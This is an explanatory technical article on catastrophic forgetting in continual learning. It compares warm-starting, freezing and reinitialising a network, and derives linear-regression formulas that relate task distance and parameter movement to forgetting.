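# Warm-starting, freezing or reinitialising a neural network on a new task, and whether parameter distance predicts forgetting

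## Training a network on one task after another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Continual learning means training one network on several such sets, called tasks, one after another. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, sometimes to zero, as the network learns a later one. An engineer can affect the size of this drop by choosing the weights from which training on the new task starts and how much training may change them.

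CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, supplies a standard example. Researchers split it into ten tasks of ten classes each, so that a classifier learns ten classes, then ten others, and so on. For every image the classifier computes a score for each class. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

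$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the full list of parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, write sequential training as a repetition of this rule: a fixed number of steps on the first task's examples, then the same number on the second task's, starting from the weights at the end of the first task. Once the second task begins, the loss covers only the new images, so the updates no longer use the old ones.

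The new steps are therefore likely to push the weights away from the values that suited the first task. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that researchers expected this early on but thought the harm might be mild. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their examples, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

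Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained an 18-layer network on them in turn, with no measure against forgetting. Accuracy on the first ten classes was 54.8% after the first task and 0% after the tenth, when the network scored 75.1% on the last ten. Guessing among ten classes would have given 10%, so the network was probably choosing among all the classes and giving old images newer labels. When they retrained only the last layer on the first task's images, accuracy on that task recovered to 41.5%. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) had reported a similar result on CIFAR-10, where retraining the top few layers nearly restored the old accuracy.

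Much of the damage therefore seems to be near the output. Trivedi and Melwani make the stronger claim that the old knowledge survives and has only become inaccessible. This is harder to establish, because the repair needed the old images, and layers trained on the other ninety classes might work fairly well for the first ten even if they retained nothing specific to them. Elsewhere, the paper gives the first task's starting accuracy as 63.0%, which would make the recovery about two thirds rather than the three quarters it reports.

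Measured forgetting also depends on whether the test identifies the task each image comes from. If it does, the network only has to choose among that task's ten classes, and it can use a separate output layer for each task. Choosing among all the classes seen so far is much harder, so forgetting figures from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

### Measuring what a network keeps and what it learns

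Let $a_{m,k}$ be the accuracy on task $k$, on images held back from training, after the network has finished training on task $m$. For a series of $M$ tasks, He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, define three measures:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} a_{M,k}$$

$$\text{current-task accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} a_{k,k}$$

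$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M-1}\left(a_{k,k}-a_{M,k}\right)$$

Average accuracy is the network's accuracy averaged over all tasks after it has finished training. Current-task accuracy is its accuracy on each task just after learning that task. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy from that point to the end of training, or equivalently the average rise in error. As an example with invented figures, suppose two classifiers learn the first ten classes equally well and then train on the second ten.

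| | First task, before the second | First task, after the second | Second task | Average accuracy | Current-task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |
| Classifier B | 80% | 78% | 42% | 60% | 61% | 2 points |

A and B have the same average accuracy, but A has learned the new classes and lost many of the old, while B has kept the old and barely learned the new. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme example of a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, which has the same average as one with the scores reversed. Average accuracy equals current-task accuracy minus $(M-1)/M$ times forgetting, which is 75 − 15 for A and 61 − 1 for B. A method can therefore reduce forgetting without raising average accuracy, if current-task accuracy falls by as much as the forgetting term.

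Forgetting can also be negative. If B's accuracy on the first task had risen to 83%, its forgetting would have been −3 points, meaning that training on the second task had improved its performance on the first. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting using test error, partly to capture such improvements. An earlier analysis used error on the training examples, which can't fall any further once a network fits them perfectly.

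### Ways to begin the second task

A warm start begins training on the new task from the weights learned on the old one. The simplest version is the full update, in which every parameter can change. Frozen training also starts warm, but it holds most parameters fixed and trains only a small block. In the image classifier, that block might be the last few layers, while the earlier layers keep their weights from training on the first ten classes.

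Reinitialisation, or a fresh start, discards the old weights and draws new random ones. The usual motive is plasticity, a network's ability to learn new data as well as a freshly initialised one would, which can decline over long training. Between a warm start and a fresh one lie partial resets. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, proposed one that they call "shrink and perturb", which replaces each old weight $\theta$ by

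$$\lambda\theta + p, \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where $p$ is a small random number drawn from a normal distribution. With $\lambda$ near 1 and little noise this is almost a warm start; with $\lambda$ near 0 it is almost a fresh one. Other methods reset only some of the parameters. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, describe the difficulty common to such methods: a mild reset restores too little plasticity and an aggressive one erases useful knowledge.

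An adaptive update follows a rule that sets, task by task or parameter by parameter, how much may change. He and colleagues compare the gradient of the new task with that of the previous one and free more of the network for training when the two point in different directions. A rule that works parameter by parameter can take the form of a penalty added to the loss,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{*}),$$

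where $\theta^{*}$ holds the old weights and $\Sigma$ holds estimates of how much each of them matters to the old task. Changing an important weight then costs more than changing an unimportant one.

He and colleagues call the full update "initialized training" because it starts from the old weights. The term is easily misread as reinitialisation, which is nearly the opposite. They claim that freezing works better when tasks are close together, but they compare freezing only with a full update from the old weights, so their claim provides no evidence for or against starting from new random weights.

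The phrase "update magnitude" in the same paper's title is also ambiguous. It can refer to the number of trainable parameters, the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or the distance the weights finally move. An update can be small by one of these measures and large by another. For example, freezing nine tenths of a network doesn't limit how far the remaining tenth can move.

### Two meanings of distance

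If each parameter is a coordinate, every setting of the weights is a point in space, and the distance between any two settings can be measured. Task distance is the distance between the point that solves the first task and the point that solves the second. It depends on the tasks and not on the training method. Distance moved is the distance between the weights before and after training on the new task. It varies with the learning rate, the number of steps, the examples available and the share of parameters that are not frozen.

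The distance moved in training can differ from the task distance even in a model with two weights. Let the model's output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose that it has solved the first task exactly, at weights (1, 1), and that the ideal weights for the second task are (2, 7). The task distance is $\sqrt{1^2+6^2}$, or about 6.1. Suppose also that the second task has a single training example, the input (1, 0) with correct output 2. Only the first weight affects the output for that input, so gradient descent raises it from 1 to 2 and leaves the second weight unchanged. Training ends at (2, 1), where the model fits the example perfectly, and the distance moved is 1.

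The weights can also move far when the task distance is zero. Suppose both tasks have the same ideal weights, (1, 7). The first task's only example was the input (1, 0) with output 1, and training from (0, 0) ended at (1, 0). The second task's only example is the input (0, 1) with output 7, so gradient descent moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 7), a distance of 7.

Lin and colleagues measure error in linear models of this kind as the squared distance from the ideal weights. By that measure, the short move in the first case raises the old task's error from 0 to 1, while the long move in the second lowers it from 49 to 0, which is negative forgetting. The numbers are contrived, but the mechanism is general in overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the data, and in the linear case gradient descent ends at the one nearest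 its starting point. That setting may not be near the ideal weights.

Task distance is also hard to define for real classifiers, because no single set of weights "solves" a task. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that in some standard benchmarks the tasks differ in how the input pixels are arranged, and the distance between ideal weights does not capture this difference.

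Researchers have other ways to measure how much training changes a network. One is distance weighted by importance, which counts a parameter's change more heavily if the old task depends on that parameter. Another is the change in internal activations, the values computed inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as features that rotate, fade or become misaligned with the later layers that use them. A third is the change in the network's outputs, often measured by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

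### Whether the old data remain

If the engineer no longer has images of the first ten classes when the second ten arrive, training can use only the new images, and forgetting is the main danger. Reinitialising the network then loses the old task entirely, because the trained weights are the only remaining record of it. If the engineer has kept the old images, training can run on all twenty classes together, so the loss still includes the old task. Forgetting is then less of a concern, and the main questions are how well the final network performs and how much computation it takes to reach that performance.

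Research on continual learning has mostly assumed that a method can keep little or none of its old data. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, note that many image benchmarks let a method store 20 old examples per class, about 4% of the training data. They think this limit is unrealistic because storage is much cheaper than computation. Storing a terabyte cost under 25 dollars a month in 2024, while a machine with eight high-end graphics processors could cost over 30 dollars an hour. When they stored more examples, their networks forgot less but became worse at learning new classes. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies often avoid this trade-off by keeping all their data and retraining from scratch at intervals, at great expense.

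Ash and Adams kept the old data and found that warm-started networks ended up less accurate on unseen images than freshly initialised ones. This result concerns plasticity rather than forgetting, so it gives no reason to reinitialise a network whose old data are lost. A method that prevented all forgetting and kept full plasticity might still not match training on everything at once. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) argues that learning from old and new examples side by side has its own benefit, even when both come from the same distribution.

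Researchers take four positions on these choices. Some would keep the old weights and change them as little as the new task allows. Others would start from new or partly reset weights, mainly when the old data are still available. He et al. argue for freezing most parameters when tasks are similar, and others try to calculate how large each update should be. Researchers also disagree on two factual questions. The first is whether networks forget less when tasks are more similar or, as *The Joint Effect* found in a sufficiently overparameterised linear model, forget most when similarity is intermediate. The second is whether the distance the parameters move predicts forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, find that change in outputs predicts it much better, while *MixSD* (2026) emphasises the direction in which the parameters move.

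## Two tasks in linear regression, where the effect of distance can be calculated

In linear regression, each task can have one ideal set of weights, so the distance between tasks is an exact number. It is harder to define for a real classifier. Lin and colleagues used a linear regression model to calculate how much forgetting a warm start causes on average. For two tasks, the result is a short formula, and the same reasoning gives the error after a fresh start.

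### The model

The model extends the earlier two-weight example to $p$ weights, one for each input number. On the old task, an input $x$ has the output

$$y = x^\top w_1 + z,$$

where $w_1$ holds the task's ideal weights and $z$ is random label noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each input number comes independently from a standard normal distribution. The new task has the same form, with ideal weights $w_2$. Each task supplies $n$ examples, and $p$ is larger than $n+1$, so the model is overparameterised.

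Gradient descent trains the model on the old task, from all-zero weights to $\hat w_1$, and then on the new task, from $\hat w_1$ to $\hat w_2$. Each run continues until the model fits every example of its task exactly. The second run is a full update, with no old examples and no other protection against forgetting.

As before, the error of weights $w$ on the old task is their squared distance from the ideal weights, $\|w-w_1\|^2$. For inputs of this kind, it equals the mean squared error of the model's predictions on new, noise-free examples. All-zero weights have an error of $\|w_1\|^2$, so a trained model with a larger error does worse on the old task than a model that always predicts zero.

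One more quantity appears throughout:

$$r = 1-\frac{n}{p}.$$

It is the share of the $p$ dimensions that one task's examples leave undetermined. With 50 examples and 100 weights, $r$ is one half.

### Why gradient descent stops at the nearest exact fit

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give a short argument for which of the many exact fits gradient descent reaches. The gradient of the squared error is

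$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(x_j^\top w - y_j\right)x_j ,$$

a weighted sum of the training inputs. However many steps training takes, it can therefore move the weights only in directions that are combinations of those $n$ inputs. Exactly one of the exact fits is reachable in this way. The move to it is perpendicular to the set of exact fits, because any change that leaves all the outputs the same is perpendicular to every input. The perpendicular route is also the shortest, so gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point.

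A linear model with two weights starts at (1, 1) and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and correct output 1. Its initial output is 3. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights move along that direction until they reach (0.6, 0.2), where the output is 1. The weights (1, 0) also fit the example, but they are farther from the start, at a distance of 1 rather than 0.89.

Gunasekar and colleagues show that, if training converges, the endpoint doesn't depend on the step size or the number of examples used in each step. This is specific to gradient descent. They also ran a form of natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights, on the same example from the same start. It reached different exact fits with different step sizes.

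In this model, gradient descent from a warm start therefore makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new examples exactly, even without a penalty for moving them. Any forgetting occurs despite this minimal change.

### Training as a random projection

Any vector $v$ splits into a part $Pv$ that lies in the directions covered by the new task's inputs and a part $(I-P)v$ perpendicular to all of them. Without label noise, training on the new task gives

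$$\hat w_2 = (I-P)\,\hat w_1 + P\,w_2 .$$

The new task's ideal weights replace the old weights in the directions that the new examples cover, while the old weights stay unchanged in all other directions. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, state the same result for a model that has learned its first task perfectly.

The inputs have no preferred direction, so the $n$ directions they cover are a random selection from the $p$-dimensional space. On average, a fixed vector has a share $n/p$ of its squared length inside the selection and a share $r$ outside it:

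$$\mathbb{E}\|Pv\|^2=(1-r)\|v\|^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|(I-P)v\|^2=r\|v\|^2 .$$

Label noise adds to the error because the model fits the noise exactly too. The average addition from one round of training is

$$s=\frac{n\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

The quantity with $p-n-1$ in its denominator becomes very large when the number of weights, $p$, is only slightly above the number of examples, $n$. (One line of Lin and colleagues' proof has $p-n+1$ instead, but their theorem has the correct denominator.)

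Now suppose that training on the new task starts from any weights $a$ chosen without looking at the new examples, and let $i$ be either task. The difference between the final weights and $w_i$ consists of $(I-P)(a-w_i)$, which training did not touch, and $P(w_2-w_i)$, plus the effect of noise. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the expected error on task $i$ is

$$r\,\|a-w_i\|^2+(1-r)\,\|w_2-w_i\|^2+s .$$

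Training therefore multiplies the starting weights' error on task $i$ by $r$. It then adds $1-r$ times the squared distance between task $i$ and the new task, plus noise. The starting weights affect only the first term.

### The formula for forgetting

The same rule covers the old task's own training, which starts from $a=0$. Its error just after that training is

$$r\|w_1\|^2+s .$$

Training on the new task multiplies this error by $r$ and adds the other terms, which gives

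$$r\left(r\|w_1\|^2+s\right)+(1-r)\|w_2-w_1\|^2+s .$$

Forgetting is the later error minus the earlier one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{forgetting}] = (r^2-r)\|w_1\|^2+\frac{n}{p}\|w_2-w_1\|^2+\frac{nr\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

This is Lin and colleagues' two-task result. The middle term is the error added by the distance between the tasks, and the last is the error added by fitting noise a second time. The first term is negative, since $r^2$ is smaller than $r$. It arises because the old task's examples left part of $w_1$ undetermined, and the new examples can determine some of it. If the two tasks are identical, the new examples are more examples of the old task, and the old task's error falls.

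Without noise the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{forgetting}]=(1-r)\left(\|w_2-w_1\|^2-r\|w_1\|^2\right),$$

so forgetting is positive only if the squared task distance exceeds $r\|w_1\|^2$. For ideal weights of equal length, this means that the cosine of the angle between them is below $1-r/2$. (The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Label noise lowers the threshold, and enough of it makes forgetting positive at any distance.

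The negative term is present only if the old task was learned incompletely. If training on the new task started from $w_1$, expected forgetting without noise would be $(n/p)\|w_2-w_1\|^2$, which is positive at every distance above zero. A network that has learned its first task very well has less to gain from the second, so it is probably less likely to show negative forgetting.

Lin and colleagues also point out that forgetting approaches zero as the number of weights grows with the number of examples fixed, and they suggest that a larger model has a larger memory. The formulas support a less encouraging explanation, which is that the model has learned almost nothing it could forget. As $p$ grows, $r$ approaches 1, and the error just after learning the old task approaches $\|w_1\|^2$, the error of all-zero weights.

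When examples outnumber weights by at least two, the new examples determine all the weights, so training reaches the same solution from a warm or a fresh start. Expected forgetting then equals the squared task distance. In linear regression, the choice of start matters only when the model is overparameterised or training stops early.

The results above concern error on new examples, whereas *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) measures forgetting on the old training examples. It considers cases such as a pedestrian detector trained in one country and then in another, where one set of weights could serve both but the inputs differ. By its measure, such a model can forget even when the task distance is zero. For example, with 50 examples per task, 100 weights, no noise and identical ideal weights of length 1, training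 on the second task lowers the error on new examples from 0.50 to 0.25 but raises the mean squared error on the first 50 examples from 0 to about 0.12.

### Warm and fresh starts compared

Lin and colleagues define the difference between the new-task errors of a warm and a fresh start, but they do not calculate it. They also mistakenly treat a positive difference as a benefit. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (Zhao, Su and Yang, 2025) uses the same kind of difference and correctly treats a negative value as the benefit. The comparison worked out here follows from the rule above, with the fresh start at $a=0$ and the warm start at $a=\hat w_1$.

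On the old task, without noise, the errors after training on the new one are:

$$\text{warm: } r^2\|w_1\|^2+(1-r)\|w_2-w_1\|^2,$$

$$\text{fresh: } r\|w_1\|^2+(1-r)\|w_2-w_1\|^2 .$$

The fresh start's error on the old task is higher than the warm start's by $r(1-r)\|w_1\|^2$, whatever the distance between the tasks. Distance raises the error equally in both cases, because it affects the error only through directions that the new examples overwrite from any starting point. Only the warm start keeps the weights learned on the old task in the remaining directions.

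On the new task the errors are:

$$\text{warm: } r^2\|w_2\|^2+r(1-r)\|w_2-w_1\|^2,$$

$$\text{fresh: } r\|w_2\|^2 .$$

Here distance decides the matter. The warm start has the lower error exactly when

$$\|w_2-w_1\|^2<\|w_2\|^2,$$

that is, when the new task's ideal weights are nearer to the old task's than to zero. For ideal weights of equal length, the cosine has to be above one half. The condition does not involve $n$ or $p$, and it would be the same if the model had learned the old task perfectly.

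Label noise tightens the condition to

$$\|w_2-w_1\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}<\|w_2\|^2 .$$

The extra term represents noise that the model fitted on the old task and carries into the new one. With ideal weights of length 1, 50 examples per task and a noise variance of 0.1, the cosine has to exceed about 0.60 if the model has 100 weights and about 0.83 if it has 60. With 55 weights, the extra term alone is larger than 1, so the warm start has the higher new-task error even if the two tasks are identical. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a related effect, in which poor pretrained weights can do worse than the smallest exact fit and error peaks when the first task has about as many weights as examples.

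Noise changes the old-task comparison as well. The fresh start's disadvantage there becomes

$$r(1-r)\left(\|w_1\|^2-\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}\right),$$

which is negative in the model with 55 weights. This happens exactly when the weights learned on the old task are worse than all-zero weights on that task. So a fresh start preserves the old task better only if there was nothing worth preserving.

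In practice, a fresh start uses small random weights instead of zeros. In this model, random starting weights with average squared length $m$ add $rm$ to the error on both tasks. Zero is therefore the best fresh start, so the comparison slightly favours reinitialisation.

A partial reset can do better on the new task than either a full warm start or reinitialising. Suppose training on the new task starts from $\lambda\hat w_1$, which is "shrink and perturb" without the random perturbation. If there is no label noise and the two tasks' ideal weights have equal length, the value of $\lambda$ that minimises new-task error is the cosine of the angle between those weights, as long as it isn't negative. The best value for the old task is 1, a full warm start. An engineer who knew the cosine could choose a compromise between the two values, but calculating the cosine requires knowing the new task's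 ideal weights.

### A worked example

Let $n=50$ and $p=100$, so that $r=0.5$, and let both tasks have ideal weights of length 1 and no label noise. Just after the old task, the error on it is 0.50. The squared task distance is $2(1-\text{cosine})$, or 0.4 at a cosine of 0.8 and 1.6 at a cosine of 0.2. The formulas give these expected values after training on the new task:

| Cosine | Start | Old-task error | New-task error | Squared distance moved |
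|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Warm | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | Fresh | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Warm | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | Fresh | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a cosine of 0.8, the warm start does better than the fresh start on both tasks, and forgetting is −0.05. At 0.2, the warm start keeps more of the old task but learns the new one less well. Its old-task error is 1.05, worse than the 1.00 of all-zero weights, so what it keeps is of little use. Shrinking the old weights to a fifth of their size before training would give a new-task error of 0.49 and an old-task error of 1.21, both slightly better than the fresh start.

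The distance moved behaves differently from task distance. Without noise, its expected square for the warm start is

$$(1-r)\left(r\|w_2\|^2+(1-r)\|w_2-w_1\|^2\right).$$

This equals the new-task error in the table only because $r=0.5$. In general, the two are fractions $1-r$ and $r$ of the squared distance between the old weights and the new ideal ones. The fresh start's move in the table is measured from zero, but its final weights are at squared distances of 0.60 and 0.90 from the old weights.

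If $n$, $p$ and the lengths of the ideal weights stay fixed, more distant tasks produce both longer moves and more forgetting, so the distance between tasks and the distance moved each predict expected forgetting perfectly. Distance moved is no longer a reliable guide when the size of the model changes. With 500 weights and a cosine of 0.2, the warm start moves a squared distance of 0.106 and its forgetting is 0.07. With 100 weights and a cosine of 0.8, it moves a squared distance of 0.35 and its forgetting is −0.05. The longer move does less harm because it goes in a more helpful direction.

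### More than two tasks

Lin and colleagues' general theorem covers any number of tasks. Each new round of training multiplies the inherited error on every earlier task by $r$, then adds the noise from fitting the current examples and $1-r$ times the squared distance between that earlier task and the current one. Average forgetting over a sequence therefore has the same three terms as before: a negative one for the size of each old task's ideal weights, a weighted sum of the squared distances between all pairs of tasks, and a positive one for noise. In simulations with eight tasks of 50 examples each, averages over 300 runs were very close to the theorem's values.

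The weights in the sum depend on the two tasks' positions in the sequence. They are all positive for the final error averaged over all tasks, so bringing any two tasks closer together lowers that error. Some can be negative for forgetting, which makes the effect of task similarity on forgetting non-monotonic.

Task order also affects both forgetting and final error, but the order that minimises one may not minimise the other. If one task differs from all the others, which share the same ideal weights, average forgetting is lowest when the odd task comes somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence. The final average error is lowest when the odd task comes first, because most of its influence on the weights has faded by the end.

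The influence of an old task on a new one also shrinks by a factor of $r$ with every task in between. Lin and colleagues tried to use this in a real network. They modified TRGP, which reuses parameters from related old tasks, to give the more recent of two related tasks a weight of 1.2 and the other 0.8. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 74.46% to 75.31%, and forgetting fell from 0.9 points to −0.13. The gain is small, and giving recent tasks more weight might help for reasons unrelated to linear regression.

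### Where the calculation stops applying

The formulas assume isotropic inputs, meaning that inputs vary equally in every direction. Images do not, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shachaf and colleagues calculate the new-task error of a warm start for inputs with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction. If the model has learned the old task perfectly and there is no noise, the error is

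$$\left\|\Sigma^{1/2}(I-P)(w_2-w_1)\right\|^2 .$$

The direction of the difference between the tasks now matters as well as its length. One experiment used 1,000 weights and inputs that varied much more in 50 directions than in the rest. It compared two pairs of tasks with the same task distance, one pair differing only in the 50 high-variance directions and the other only in the low-variance directions. For the first pair, a moderate number of examples, well below 1,000, was enough to correct the difference and bring the error to zero. With very few examples, the second pair gave the lower error instead.

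They also trained linear models to tell one handwritten digit from another and then retrained them on a different pair of digits. With 15 training images, squared task distance accounted for 68% of the variation in new-task error, and a bound that also used the covariance accounted for 89%. Distance alone was therefore a fairly good predictor of error on the new task, but these figures don't measure how much the models forgot of the old one.

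Later work relaxes some of the assumptions about inputs. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) recovers Lin and colleagues' formula for average error when there is no penalty. The inputs need not be normally distributed, but they must still be independent and vary equally. The result applies to large $n$ and $p$. Zhao and colleagues allow unequal variation in a model with a penalty on movement, but they assume that all tasks share one set of ideal weights, so the task distance is always zero.

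The two-task formula also requires training to converge on every task, but practitioners often stop earlier. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) derives the exact error when each task gets a fixed number of gradient steps. The step size has to be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$, where $X$ holds the task's inputs, or the weights can diverge. If the inputs have variance 1 and there are twice as many weights as examples, the limit is about 0.34.

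Stopping early can change which tasks cause forgetting. Suppose training is so brief that the weights move only a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way to each task's ideal weights. Starting from zero, they reach about $\varepsilon w_1$ after the first task and about $\varepsilon w_1+\varepsilon w_2$ after the second, so forgetting without noise is approximately $-2\varepsilon\,w_1^\top w_2$. Performance on the old task then improves whenever the cosine between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is positive, whereas in the worked example, where training converges, it improves only when the cosine is above 0.75.

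The most serious restriction is that the features are fixed. A linear model can change how much weight it gives each input, but unlike a deep network, it can't learn new features. Shachaf and colleagues show that this restriction matters even in deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. In these networks, two tasks can be far apart and still be easy to learn one after the other. Suppose the new task's ideal weights point in the same direction as the old task's but are three times as long. In a single-layer model that has learned the old task perfectly, the warm start's new-task error is $r\|w_2-w_1\|^2$ for isotropic inputs, or $4r\|w_1\|^2$. In the limit of infinitely many layers, with suitably small initial weights before the first task, the error is zero after a single example.

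Theory for networks that learn their features is much less complete. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) states that the conditions under which starting weights let fine-tuning learn from less data are still poorly understood. It studies a two-layer network only one step beyond the linear model, in which each input's weight is the product of two trainable numbers.

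## The case for keeping the old weights and changing them little

In linear regression, gradient descent from a warm start changes the weights by the smallest amount needed to fit the new examples. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and training may move their weights further than the new task requires. Some researchers therefore keep the old weights and restrict how far training can move them.

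*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known statement of this view. A large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so at least one setting that solves the new task probably lies close to the old weights, though Kirkpatrick and colleagues don't prove that it exists. If training stays in the region around the old weights where the old task's error is low, it may find a setting that serves both tasks. The engineer then needs neither stored examples nor a larger network.

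### What a small change can cost

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of the old task and $\Delta$ the change that training on the new task makes to them. For small changes, a second-order expansion approximates the old task's loss:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\Delta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)+\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta .$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If training on the old task ended at a minimum, the gradient there is zero and the middle term disappears, so the old task's loss rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$.

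The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature, or eigenvalue. If $\Delta_i$ is the part of the change that lies along direction $i$, and $h_i$ is the curvature in that direction, then

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\Delta_i^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. The distance moved therefore limits how much the old task's loss can rise.

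The bound assumes that training on the old task reached a minimum, that the weights then move only a short distance, and that the curvature stays roughly constant. Training often stops short of a minimum, and the curvature at the starting point may not describe the loss farther away. The bound also applies to loss on the old training examples, which is only indirectly related to accuracy on new images.

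If the weights move a distance of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 100, the old task's loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, the same move raises it by 0.00005, ten thousand times less. If the curvature stayed constant over the whole distance, the weights could move 10 in the flat direction before the loss rose by 0.5. The bound gives the most forgetting that a given distance can cause, but the actual amount can be anywhere below that.

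Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, tested the bound on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each new task rotated the images or scrambled their pixels in a fixed way. Across networks trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, the bound correlated strongly with forgetting. All the networks reached about 90% accuracy on the second task, so the ones that forgot little had still learned it.

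They also compared ordinary training with a "stable" recipe meant to produce flatter minima. The recipe uses small batches, a high learning rate that falls after each task, and dropout (switching off random units during training). On two scrambled-pixel tasks, forgetting was 19.4 with ordinary training on both and 1.6 with the stable recipe on both. Using the recipe only for the second task gave 12.5, while using it only for the first gave 4.8. How the network learned the old task therefore mattered more than how it learned the new one. This fits the idea that a flatter minimum protects the old task, although the recipe also tends to reduce how far the weights move on the second task.

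The same paper treats the move as random relative to the old task's curvature. Most directions in a large network are nearly flat, so a random move would mostly avoid the sharp ones, and forgetting would usually be far below the bound. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the real move lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, much more than if it were random. This kind of alignment persisted even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

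They split the rise in loss into three factors:

$$\text{rise}\approx\tfrac12\;\alpha\;\|\Delta\|^2\;\bar h .$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average curvature over all directions, and $\alpha$ is the curvature along the actual move divided by $\bar h$. For a random move, $\alpha$ is about 1. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was on the order of 1,000 for the actual moves, and random moves of the same length caused almost no forgetting. The approximation worked best early in training on the new task, as expected, because the expansion assumes small moves.

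Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment between the old task's sharp directions and the new task's gradients to the old weights. Training on the old task leaves each layer responding strongly to only a few combinations of its inputs. The sharp directions and the gradients both pass through these layers, which confines them to much the same small subspace. In their analysis of deep linear networks, the effect is smallest with a single layer and jumps when a second is added. The linear regression formulas therefore omit a cause of forgetting in deep networks.

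These findings support restricting how far the weights move, since a longer move in a given direction still does more damage. But they also suggest that restricting movement in the sharp directions would prevent much more damage than restricting it equally in all directions.

### Wide networks and lazy training

Another way to keep the weights near their old values is to make the network wider, with more units in each layer. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained networks of different widths on two series of tasks, without using any method to reduce forgetting. One series had five tasks of MNIST digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees. The other divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained each network for five passes through each task's data and averaged the results over five runs, using the best settings for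 each width.

| Tasks | Width | Forgetting | Current-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units | 36.9 points | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units | 26.7 points | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 37.3 points | 81.1% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 times standard | 29.4 points | 87.5% | 59.7% |

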